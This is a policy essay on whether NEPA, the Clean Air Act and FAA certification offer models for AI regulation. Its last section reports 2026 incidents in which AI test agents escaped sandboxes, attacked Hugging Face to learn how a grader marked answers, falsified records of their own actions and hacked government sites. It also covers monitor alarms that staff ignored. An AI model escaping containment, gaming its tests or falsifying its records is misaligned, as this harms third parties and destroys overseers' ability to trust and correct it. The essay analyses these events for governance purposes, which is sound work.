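Opponents of a project can sue the agency on the ground that its statement left something out. If the agency committed a serious procedural violation, a judge will typically cancel the approval until the agency fixes it, according to *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025). The judge can't order the agency to do less harm. A successful opponent therefore wins a better report and a delay. The delay may be all the opponent wanted, since it costs the developer money whatever the new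 report contains. Congress never defined how detailed a "detailed" statement must be, so an agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to add pages.

These lawsuits are common for large projects. In a sample of 355 large transport and energy projects that finished a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018, opponents sued over 28% of those that needed a full statement. They sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, half of the pipelines and 38% of the wind projects.

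Defenders of NEPA reply that disclosure changes what agencies do. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* argues that officials might never look for a project's harms unless the law required it, but regularly adopt measures to reduce the harms they find. This is plausible, though damage that an agency avoided by changing its plans is hard to count.

### How long reviews take

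*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), covers 1,903 statements. It measures the time from an agency's public notice that it would write a full statement to the finished document. The median was 3.2 years for statements finished between 2010 and 2018, 3.6 years in 2019, and 2.2 years in 2024, when agencies finished 41% of statements within two years.

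Critics of NEPA often quote longer times, partly because they use the average. CEQ's *EIS Timeline Report* (2020) gave an average of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5 for 2010 to 2018, counting up to the agency's final decision. Some very slow reviews pull the average up, including fifteen that took between 13 and 14 years. The median is a better guide to the typical project, but a developer deciding whether to invest also has to consider the risk of a very long review.

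Full statements are also rare, since about 99% of reviews take a shorter form. Environmental assessments, one of those forms, took the Department of Transportation an average of 9.6 months in the early 2020s.

CEQ's figures don't measure how much of the time NEPA itself caused, because CEQ didn't separate out pauses while a developer looked for funding or Congress argued about a budget. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the reviews, says they are rarely the main cause of delay. But CEQ also left out statements that agencies withdrew or cancelled, so its figures can't measure how many developers gave up, or never applied because they expected a long review.

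### Whether oil and gas get an easier path

In 2005 Congress created five categorical exclusions from NEPA review for oil and gas on public land. They are narrower than critics suggest when they claim that oil and gas enjoy exemptions from NEPA that wind and solar don't. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, one covers drilling at a site where a company has already drilled within the past five years, and another covers drilling in a developed field if a recent plan or environmental study treated it as foreseeable. Most of the five spare a company from repeating a review or studying already disturbed ground.

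Agencies still used the new exclusions heavily. In *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, Gaffigan (2011) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Bureau of Land Management used them to approve nearly 6,100 drilling permits in three years, about 28% of the total. The Bureau often broke the law's conditions, for instance by approving several wells under an exclusion meant for one. At first it didn't check these projects for unusual dangers, such as harm to an endangered species, though it did so before using its ordinary exclusions. In offices that seldom used the new exclusions, however, each use saved only a few hours of staff time.

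The critics are right that Congress favoured oil and gas, but wind and solar have exclusions too. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion (CX) Determinations By CX* lists solar panels and wind turbines among the projects that can skip a longer review. These exclusions came from an agency, not Congress, and apply to that department's own decisions, so they don't automatically help a company that wants to build a solar farm on land the Interior Department manages.

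In April 2025 the Department of the Interior (2025) announced that it would finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and full environmental impact statements in about 28 for oil, gas, coal, uranium and several other energy sources. Northey and Stevenson (2025), in *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month*, reported that wind and solar would not qualify. The department justified the change by citing President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency, but Courthouse News pointed out that solar was the country's fastest-growing source of electricity. A group of states challenged the emergency order in May.

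Both sides understate how hard it is to establish whether NEPA has defeated its own purpose. Opponents of projects have used it against both solar farms and pipelines, and many solar farms on private land need no federal approval. Among clean energy projects that needed a full environmental impact statement, solar had the shortest reviews, averaging just under two years according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity. To show that the Act has harmed the climate overall, critics would have to compare the emissions added by delaying clean projects with those prevented by delaying dirty ones. The favours to oil and gas are better evidence for the critics, because they show an organised industry getting relief from a law that still slows its competitors.

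### Congress and the Supreme Court cut NEPA back

Congress did not change NEPA's main text for more than fifty years. In 2023 it told agencies to finish full environmental impact statements within two years, unless they set a longer deadline, and to keep most of them to 150 pages. The average statement had been more than 600 pages. Reviews were already getting faster before the deadline, so the deadline does not explain most of the improvement up to 2024. In July 2025 Congress let developers pay 125% of a review's cost in return for a full statement within a year.

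The Supreme Court made the larger change in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah, after producing more than 3,600 pages of environmental analysis. An appeals court threw out the approval, ruling that the board hadn't adequately examined the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the pollution from refining the oil on the Gulf Coast.

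All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. In Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, Justice Kavanaugh's main opinion comes across as a rebuke to lower courts as much as a ruling on one railway line. Kavanaugh wrote that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study, and that the agency needn't consider projects separate in time or place from the one before it. Three justices agreed with the result, but only on the narrower ground that the board had no power to refuse a railway because of what other people would do with the oil.

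Kavanaugh also wrote that NEPA had left the country with fewer and more expensive railways, wind turbines and homes. The law review article on NEPA as a "Magna Carta" objects that he cited no evidence for this. The objection is fair, and the court had little need for the claim, since a judge can defer to an agency without deciding whether NEPA has helped the economy.

Lower courts followed the ruling. Agencies won 12 of the 13 later cases counted by NAEP, an association of environmental professionals. One appeals court said that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", according to ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers.

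*NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne, 2026) describes how the Trump administration had meanwhile repealed the rules that told all agencies how to carry out NEPA. Together with the court's ruling, the repeal leaves much more to each agency, and therefore to the president who appoints its head. An administration that favours oil can speed up oil projects and leave wind farms waiting, and the next one can do the reverse. Congress and the court may have removed much of the delay, but in doing so they gave officials more room to favour some projects over others.

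### The limits in the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act limits pollution directly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on the concentrations of certain common pollutants in the air, such as ozone and fine particles. It must base those limits on human health, without considering the cost of meeting them. States then write plans for meeting the limits, and other rules restrict emissions from cars and power stations. Inspectors can measure the air in Los Angeles to check whether it meets the limits.

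In 1990 Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act and ordered EPA to report periodically on its costs and benefits. The first report, published in 1997, covered 1970 to 1990. EPA compared what happened with a scenario in which pollution controls had stayed as they were in 1970. It estimated how much more pollution there would have been, how many more people would have fallen ill or died, and how much preventing this harm was worth in dollars. Its central estimate was about $22 trillion in benefits, against about half a trillion dollars in costs.

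*Valuing the Clean Air Act* (2012) notes that EPA counted only direct costs, such as the price of equipment, and concentrated on the most common pollutants. EPA's estimates therefore leave out indirect costs, such as factories that were never built, and benefits from controlling other pollutants. The estimates also depend on what would have happened without the Act. If states, courts or companies worried about their reputations would have cleaned up part of the air anyway, the Act is responsible for less of both the benefits and the costs.

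EPA's later study, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011), predicted that the 1990 changes would prevent over 230,000 early deaths in 2020. EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2011) estimated their benefits in 2020 at almost $2 trillion and their direct costs at $65 billion. The central estimate put benefits at about thirty times costs, the low estimate at three times and the high estimate at ninety times.

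### Deaths, dollars and one pollutant

Those ratios depend heavily on how many deaths EPA attributes to particles in the air and on the value placed on preventing each one, and a critic can dispute either estimate. Preventing these deaths accounts for about 85% of the benefit, a share that even a favourable commentary in The Washington Times (2011) remarked on.

Economists get that value from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. EPA's figures imply about that much:

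0.85 × $2 trillion ÷ 230,000 deaths ≈ $7.4 million per death

The Act's $65 billion cost, divided by 230,000 deaths prevented, is about $280,000 per death, so the rules would pay for themselves even if people valued preventing a death at a twenty-fifth of EPA's figure. The conclusion therefore changes little for someone who thinks EPA's figure is too high, perhaps because many of those who die early may be old and ill. A critic could also leave out the disputed deaths and count only the other 15% of the benefit, which EPA divided roughly equally among deaths from ozone, illness, and environmental gains such as clearer views.

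| Benefits counted | Approximate value in 2020 | Multiple of the $65 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| All benefits | $2 trillion | 30 |
| All except deaths from particles | $300 billion | 5 |
| All except deaths of any kind | $200 billion | 3 |

The last two rows still depend partly on the disputed science, because particles also cause some of the illness that EPA counted. EPA's estimates of prevented deaths have also changed. In 1999 it predicted that the 1990 changes would prevent about 23,000 early deaths in 2010, but in 2011 it raised that estimate to more than 160,000. New rules and newer health research explain some of the increase, but a sevenfold revision is a reason not to rely heavily on any one ratio.

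Two other weaknesses seem more important than the value placed on a life. EPA was evaluating a law that it administers, although outside experts reviewed its work. It also evaluated the rules together, and their total benefits can be thirty times their total cost even if some of the rules cost more than they are worth. The studies are therefore good evidence for the Act as a whole but poor evidence for any new rule that EPA proposes.

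### Why the two laws aged differently

The Clean Air Act sets numerical limits, so a factory owner can look up what the law requires and stop spending money once the factory meets it. NEPA sets no such limit for the statements agencies must write, and an agency learns whether it has written enough when a judge rules, perhaps years later. The public can check whether the air has become cleaner, but a 3,600-page statement about a valley is no evidence that the valley has benefited.

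A law that sets limits on harm can still backfire. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on new power stations than on existing ones, which gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty plants running. But because the EPA could measure the plants' emissions, regulators could see the problem and debate a remedy in terms of tons of pollution.

### Documents and results in AI rules

NEPA caused delay because a project had to wait for its review document, nobody knew in advance when the document was good enough, and opponents could ask a court to cancel the approval. California's disclosure duties are much less likely to stall a release, since no official has to approve the documents and only the attorney general can sue over them. A licence for each new model would be more like NEPA, especially if outsiders could challenge the licence in court. Lawmakers who want such a licence could at least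 include from the start the deadlines and page limits that Congress took half a century to add to NEPA.

A more likely failure of rules that only require documents is that a company could describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway. NEPA allows agencies to do the same with their own projects. Disclosure seems to work on federal agencies partly because a judge can strike down a decision that ignores the agency's own findings. AI companies face competition that agencies don't, and no court has to review their decision to release. But they do have to consider that an injured person's lawyer could later show the document to a jury.

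It would be better to limit the harm directly, as the Clean Air Act does, if anyone could agree on how to measure it. Air quality officials had instruments that measured pollution and decades of health records that linked it to deaths. There is no equivalent unit of AI risk. A regulator could invent one, for example by requiring that an AI agent try to break out of its test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, a developer would need about 30,000 of them without a single attempt to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, because

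(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Software can manage 30,000 test runs, but the result holds only for situations like those in the test. A model may behave differently when it can tell that nobody is testing it, and a company that must pass one particular test will be tempted to train its models for that test. Nobody knows how much danger to the public a given number of attempted breakouts represents, whereas health research supplied that link for air pollution.

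Liability avoids part of this difficulty, because a court needs to measure only past harm, but a court can't collect enough after a catastrophe. For other harms, the most useful documents may be those that help build a measure. A safety framework written in one company's own words is hard to compare with another company's. If every developer had to report how often its agents exceeded their permissions per million hours of use, counted in the same way, lawmakers could see whether the rate was rising and might eventually limit it. Such counts would suit dangers that cause small incidents as well as large ones. Lawmakers would learn much less from them about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first recorded incident might be the disaster.

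## Aviation: certification, accident investigation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Air crashes are even easier to measure than air pollution, and airlines in rich countries now have very few. People who want a safety agency for AI therefore often point to aviation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for binding rules modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, both cite FAA procedures.

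### How the system works

A company that designs an airliner in the United States can't sell it until the FAA issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the agency's standards. This is licensing in the strict sense. For failures that would probably destroy the aircraft, the guideline is a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can test a design for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the chance from the parts. Suppose a sensor fails about once in 100,000 hours, and a disaster requires two independent sensors to fail in the same hour. The chance is then about

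1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which meets the guideline. A design that relies on one such sensor misses it by a factor of 10,000. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody first has to judge which failures would be catastrophic.

When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and it has been independent of the FAA's parent department since 1975. Its independence matters most when the FAA is at fault. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters off the route when certain runways were in use, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), the text of a bill on airspace safety. *FAA Chief Accepts NTSB Report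 Citing Agency's Systemic Failures* (2026) reports that the NTSB later blamed systemic failures at the FAA, and that the FAA's head accepted its findings. The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, which the Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's Safety Conflict* criticises as a conflict of interest.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty if the mistake was accidental and the person reports it within ten days. The scheme began in 1976, after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks before the crash, but their company had warned only its own pilots.

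Reports help only if someone acts on them. In about three years before the 2025 collision, helicopters and airliners came close to each other around Reagan airport more than 15,000 times. *FAA to take action after fatal collision exposed safety gaps* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) says the FAA faced harsh criticism for failing to address near misses.

Liability works unusually well for air crashes. Under an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, an airline owes a dead passenger's family compensation up to a fixed sum even if it did nothing wrong. It owes more unless it can prove it wasn't negligent. Families can also sue the manufacturer. Investigators usually find the cause, and the companies usually have enough money or insurance to pay. By Shavell's criteria, this makes the case for safety rules weaker in aviation than for the worst AI harms, but governments still license airliners.

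### How much of the safety record regulation explains

By an MIT estimate, the risk of an airline passenger dying on a given flight fell worldwide from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. American airlines did even better. From 2010 to 2018 they operated more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger in total died in an accident, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

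Some of this improvement would have happened without the FAA. Jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced. Airlines wanted reliable engines anyway, because a grounded plane earns nothing. Insurers have decades of crash records, so they can charge careless airlines more.

Airlines' fear for their reputations also gives them a reason to fly safely, but the history of Lion Air, an Indonesian budget carrier, suggests that this incentive has limits. From its founding in 1999 to 2018, the airline had ten accidents that killed 25 people, and the EU banned it from European airports from 2007 to 2016. Passengers evidently kept buying its tickets, because in 2011, during the ban, it placed what was then the largest order in Boeing's history.

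Comparing countries gives some evidence for regulation. The MIT researchers found that the risk of death in the most dangerous group of countries was more than thirty times the risk in the safest group. Better aircraft can't explain that gap, because airlines everywhere buy the same Boeing and Airbus models. Strict regulators may explain part of it, but the safest countries also tend to have better airports, radar and pilot training.

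Dividing the credit between regulators and engineers is even harder. In the 1970s the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. A private company had invented the device, and careful airlines would have bought it without the rule, but the rule made the others buy it too.

In an undergraduate history thesis, *Divided by Design*, Woolard (2026) argues that institutional reform, especially separating investigators from regulators, had to come before lasting improvements in safety. The timing doesn't settle whether this is right, because the risk of death roughly halved in each decade from the 1970s to the 2000s, with no obvious break pointing to one reform. Regulation probably contributed a good deal to this decline, but nobody can say how much.

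### What the United States deregulated in 1978

From 1938 to 1978 the federal government also controlled the airline business. A separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out those controls and eventually the agency. The FAA kept its power over aircraft design, maintenance and pilots.

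Critics of AI regulation often fail to distinguish between regulating fares and regulating safety. In The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, Ann Coulter recalls that established airlines warned that competition would make planes fall out of the sky, whereas fares and fatal crashes have both fallen since deregulation. She is right about both, and has good reason to distrust companies that cite safety when they want protection from rivals. But the FAA kept certifying every airliner while crashes fell. The history shows that the government could stop fixing fares without making flying more dangerous, but not what would have happened if it had also stopped checking aircraft.

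In AI, a law limiting how many companies could train frontier models would resemble the rules that Congress abolished, while a mandatory test open to any company would resemble the ones it kept. Such a test can still keep out competitors if it is expensive enough. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners partly because certification is expensive, though the cost of developing an airliner probably matters more.

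### How Boeing came to certify the 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. It put larger engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and the engines' size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

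For more than fifty years the FAA has let some of the manufacturers' own employees check designs on its behalf, because its staff is limited and those employees know the product. On the MAX, Boeing employees called authorised representatives did this work, acting for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA.

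Boeing had a strong motive to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. The discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

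By then Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly if MCAS switched on by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond, and he called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing could justify relying on a single sensor only if pilots would quickly correct a false reading. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

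In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speeds and didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know MCAS had become more powerful.

On 28 October 2018 a bad sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut the power to the tail controls, and they landed safely. The captain logged some of the warnings he had seen but didn't mention the switches. The next morning a new crew took off in the same plane and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

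That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### What investigators found and Congress changed

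In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing's concealment and what they called regulatory capture at the FAA. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure". Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also criticised both organisations and concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

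The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process also allowed a Boeing engineer to work on a design and then approve it for the FAA, as World of Aviation reported, so better enforcement of the existing rules would not have prevented this.

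In January 2020, however, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation as an effective part of a very safe system. This can be reconciled with the view that delegation was the problem. Delegation is supposed to cover familiar, low-risk parts, leaving the FAA to examine anything new or critical. That works if the FAA can tell which parts are new and critical, but for MCAS, the FAA relied on Boeing for that information.

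Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS and later changes to them. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and must review the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates work on a critical system. The Act also allows larger fines for pressuring those employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Fines had been small before. Boeing initially paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement covering 13 investigations, after roughly five years in which it made more than $80 billion in gross profit.

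The reforms did much to close the gap that let MCAS through certification, but they didn't make Boeing a careful company. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The inspector general's list of open recommendations still includes updating the rule that governs how much of an old design the FAA re-examines when a company adds new technology to it.

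### When the regulator needs the company's experts

An AI regulator would depend on developers at least as heavily as the FAA depends on Boeing. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a case study of the FAA by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the shortage of in-house expertise as an obstacle to AI governance across the federal government. A regulator could try to hire more engineers, but AI companies can pay them more.

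Outside evaluators would help only if they were more independent than Boeing's authorised representatives. An evaluator who relies on an AI developer for next year's contract is under much the same pressure as those representatives were. It would be safer if the regulator chose the evaluator, or at least if a developer couldn't drop one for bad results. Evaluators should also have to report worrying results directly to the regulator, a duty that the people who knew about the 10-second test did not have.

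The most useful lesson from the MAX case is to check what a safety claim assumes about people. A developer might say that an AI agent is safe because an employee will notice if it misbehaves and shut it down. A regulator should ask how long employees took to notice in tests. The regulator should also decide in advance how much a company can change an approved model before testing it again. Developers update their models far more often than Boeing redesigns the 737, so if small changes are exempt, they could add up to a very different system that nobody has retested.

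### Which of aviation's conditions AI meets

Aviation regulators learned mainly from failures that were frequent, visible and easy to count, and they had engineering standards that most experts accepted. AI partly meets the first condition, since developers' systems often fail in small ways and several agents broke out of their controls in 2026, giving investigators plenty to study. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, observes that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. That approach is reasonable for air crashes, the worst of which killed fewer than 600 people on board, but it would be terrible for engineered pandemics.

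AI incidents are harder for outsiders to detect than airliner crashes. A developer may be the only one who knows that its agent escaped, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) described incident reporting as voluntary and inconsistent, with no independent check on accuracy. California has since required large developers to report critical incidents, which helps with the most serious cases. *Beyond Training* discusses proposals by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to go further by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators.

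Incident rates are also harder to calculate for AI than for aviation. Airlines know how many flights they operate, but there is no agreed measure of AI use. A rise in reported AI incidents could therefore mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention.

AI differs most from aviation in its standards. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, and models change so quickly that pre-release tests have to keep changing too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's regulatory proposal, found that most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the proposal relied on didn't exist yet. Aviation regulators face the same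 problem with AI in the cockpit. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) concludes that traditional certification is inadequate for systems this opaque and unpredictable.

An agency that copied the FAA's licensing today would therefore have no standard like the one-in-a-billion guideline. It could adopt NTSB-style investigations and confidential reporting much sooner, because investigators can start with a failure and access to the records. Their findings could also help engineers agree on a standard.

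## The Hugging Face attack and the limits of voluntary restraint

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public had to rely on what the two companies chose to publish and on three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited in. Their reports still record the failure in unusual detail, enough to check what each existing protection did, which is the second of the five questions.

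### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. For these tests, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, so the results would show the models' full ability.

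Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how ExploitGym marked answers so that they could fool it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's marking was simpler than they assumed and answers they already had would have passed. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and then went back to the goal of solving the task.

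Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this, but people there had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' activity disabled one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing on 7 July, though the managers responsible for the response didn't understand that agents were communicating with each other. By the next day agents were back on the internet.

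Hugging Face found the break-in itself, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's agents did not begin until 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended, when OpenAI received an alarm about its own systems. Once it knew, OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

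OpenAI (2026) wrote in that first announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alarm on 19 July, but the later timeline is less favourable to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

The detection tools did better than the people who read their output. A law that required more monitoring would therefore not have changed the decision on 27 June unless it also specified who had to stop a run and when.

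OpenAI also had protections that would probably have helped, but its own caution did not lead it to use them. In tests after the attack, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions, according to the OpenAI technical report. When OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had a reason to remove safeguards that would have made the models refuse the exercises, but it had much less reason to go without a reviewer that could have alerted staff while leaving the agents free to attempt them.

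### Investigators who need an invitation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more access than the public had any right to expect, including more than a thousand unredacted records of agents at work. It invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about the data and let them run more experiments, then to give them a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

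OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It limited the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. It also excluded its own investigation and its planned fixes, so the researchers couldn't assess why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The researchers say the removals didn't affect their conclusions except where noted.

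Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their findings. An air crash investigator doesn't have to worry about this, because the airline can't refuse the next investigation. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* concluded that if companies won't volunteer that kind of access after a serious incident, a law should require it.

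The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outsiders to establish whether particular training taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it can't be done in six days on someone else's premises.

The agents tried to find ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the researchers checked contained small falsifications. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That forecast seems too strong, since more incidents followed within weeks. But investigators may have less evidence to work from in future attacks if agents get better at falsifying records.

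### Incidents that outsiders learn about late

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, also during hacking tests. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that OpenAI's agents later hacked government websites. It also reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and that one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

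OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Until a government hears about a breach, it can't check what an agent saw or warn the people affected. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruder, but a victim that doesn't notice depends entirely on the developer to find the incident in its records and report it promptly, even though the developer has the most to lose from doing so.

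This is the clearest gap that the 2026 incidents expose, but it is narrow. Requiring companies to report quickly to the victim and to a public body would address most of it without giving officials any say over which models a company may build.

### What existing law reaches

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computers and lets victims sue. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, thinks a person who knowingly did what the agents did would plainly have broken the law. But as Just Security explains, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. An AI agent can't go to prison, and the people who ran the test apparently didn't intend a break-in. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, therefore treat whether the Act covers the company as an open question.

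In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI and how its case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He said he had never meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended to get into computers without permission, and he had written the program to do that.

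That difference favours OpenAI, which set its agents to attack practice targets. A prosecutor could point to the alarm on 27 June, but carrying on after a warning looks more like recklessness than an intention to enter Hugging Face's systems. Schneier's complaint is still fair as a criticism of the law. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the British firm Mishcon de Reya finds a similar possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer crime statute and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can do real harm online.

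Intent is less of a problem in civil law. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawyers think most suits would claim negligence, so a plaintiff would have to show that the developer failed to take sensible precautions against a foreseeable harm. After July 2026, it became much harder for any developer to argue that an agent's escape was unforeseeable. OpenAI's published timeline would also help a plaintiff considerably.

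By Shavell's conditions, this was close to an ideal case for liability, since Hugging Face knew OpenAI was responsible and OpenAI could easily pay. Yet the prospect of a lawsuit didn't lead anyone to stop the run in June. That may be because no court had yet made a developer pay for such an escape, in which case one large judgment could change how the whole industry runs its tests. But someone would have to sue, and Hugging Face had little reason to. According to Schneier's post, the customer content that the agents reached was limited to five datasets, apparently connected with the exercises. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

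Customers and investors had even less reason to react. The attack didn't expose OpenAI's customers' data or interrupt its products, and a hack of another company costs shareholders money only if it leads to damages, delays or lost sales. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after the admission, OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington urging a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

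### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

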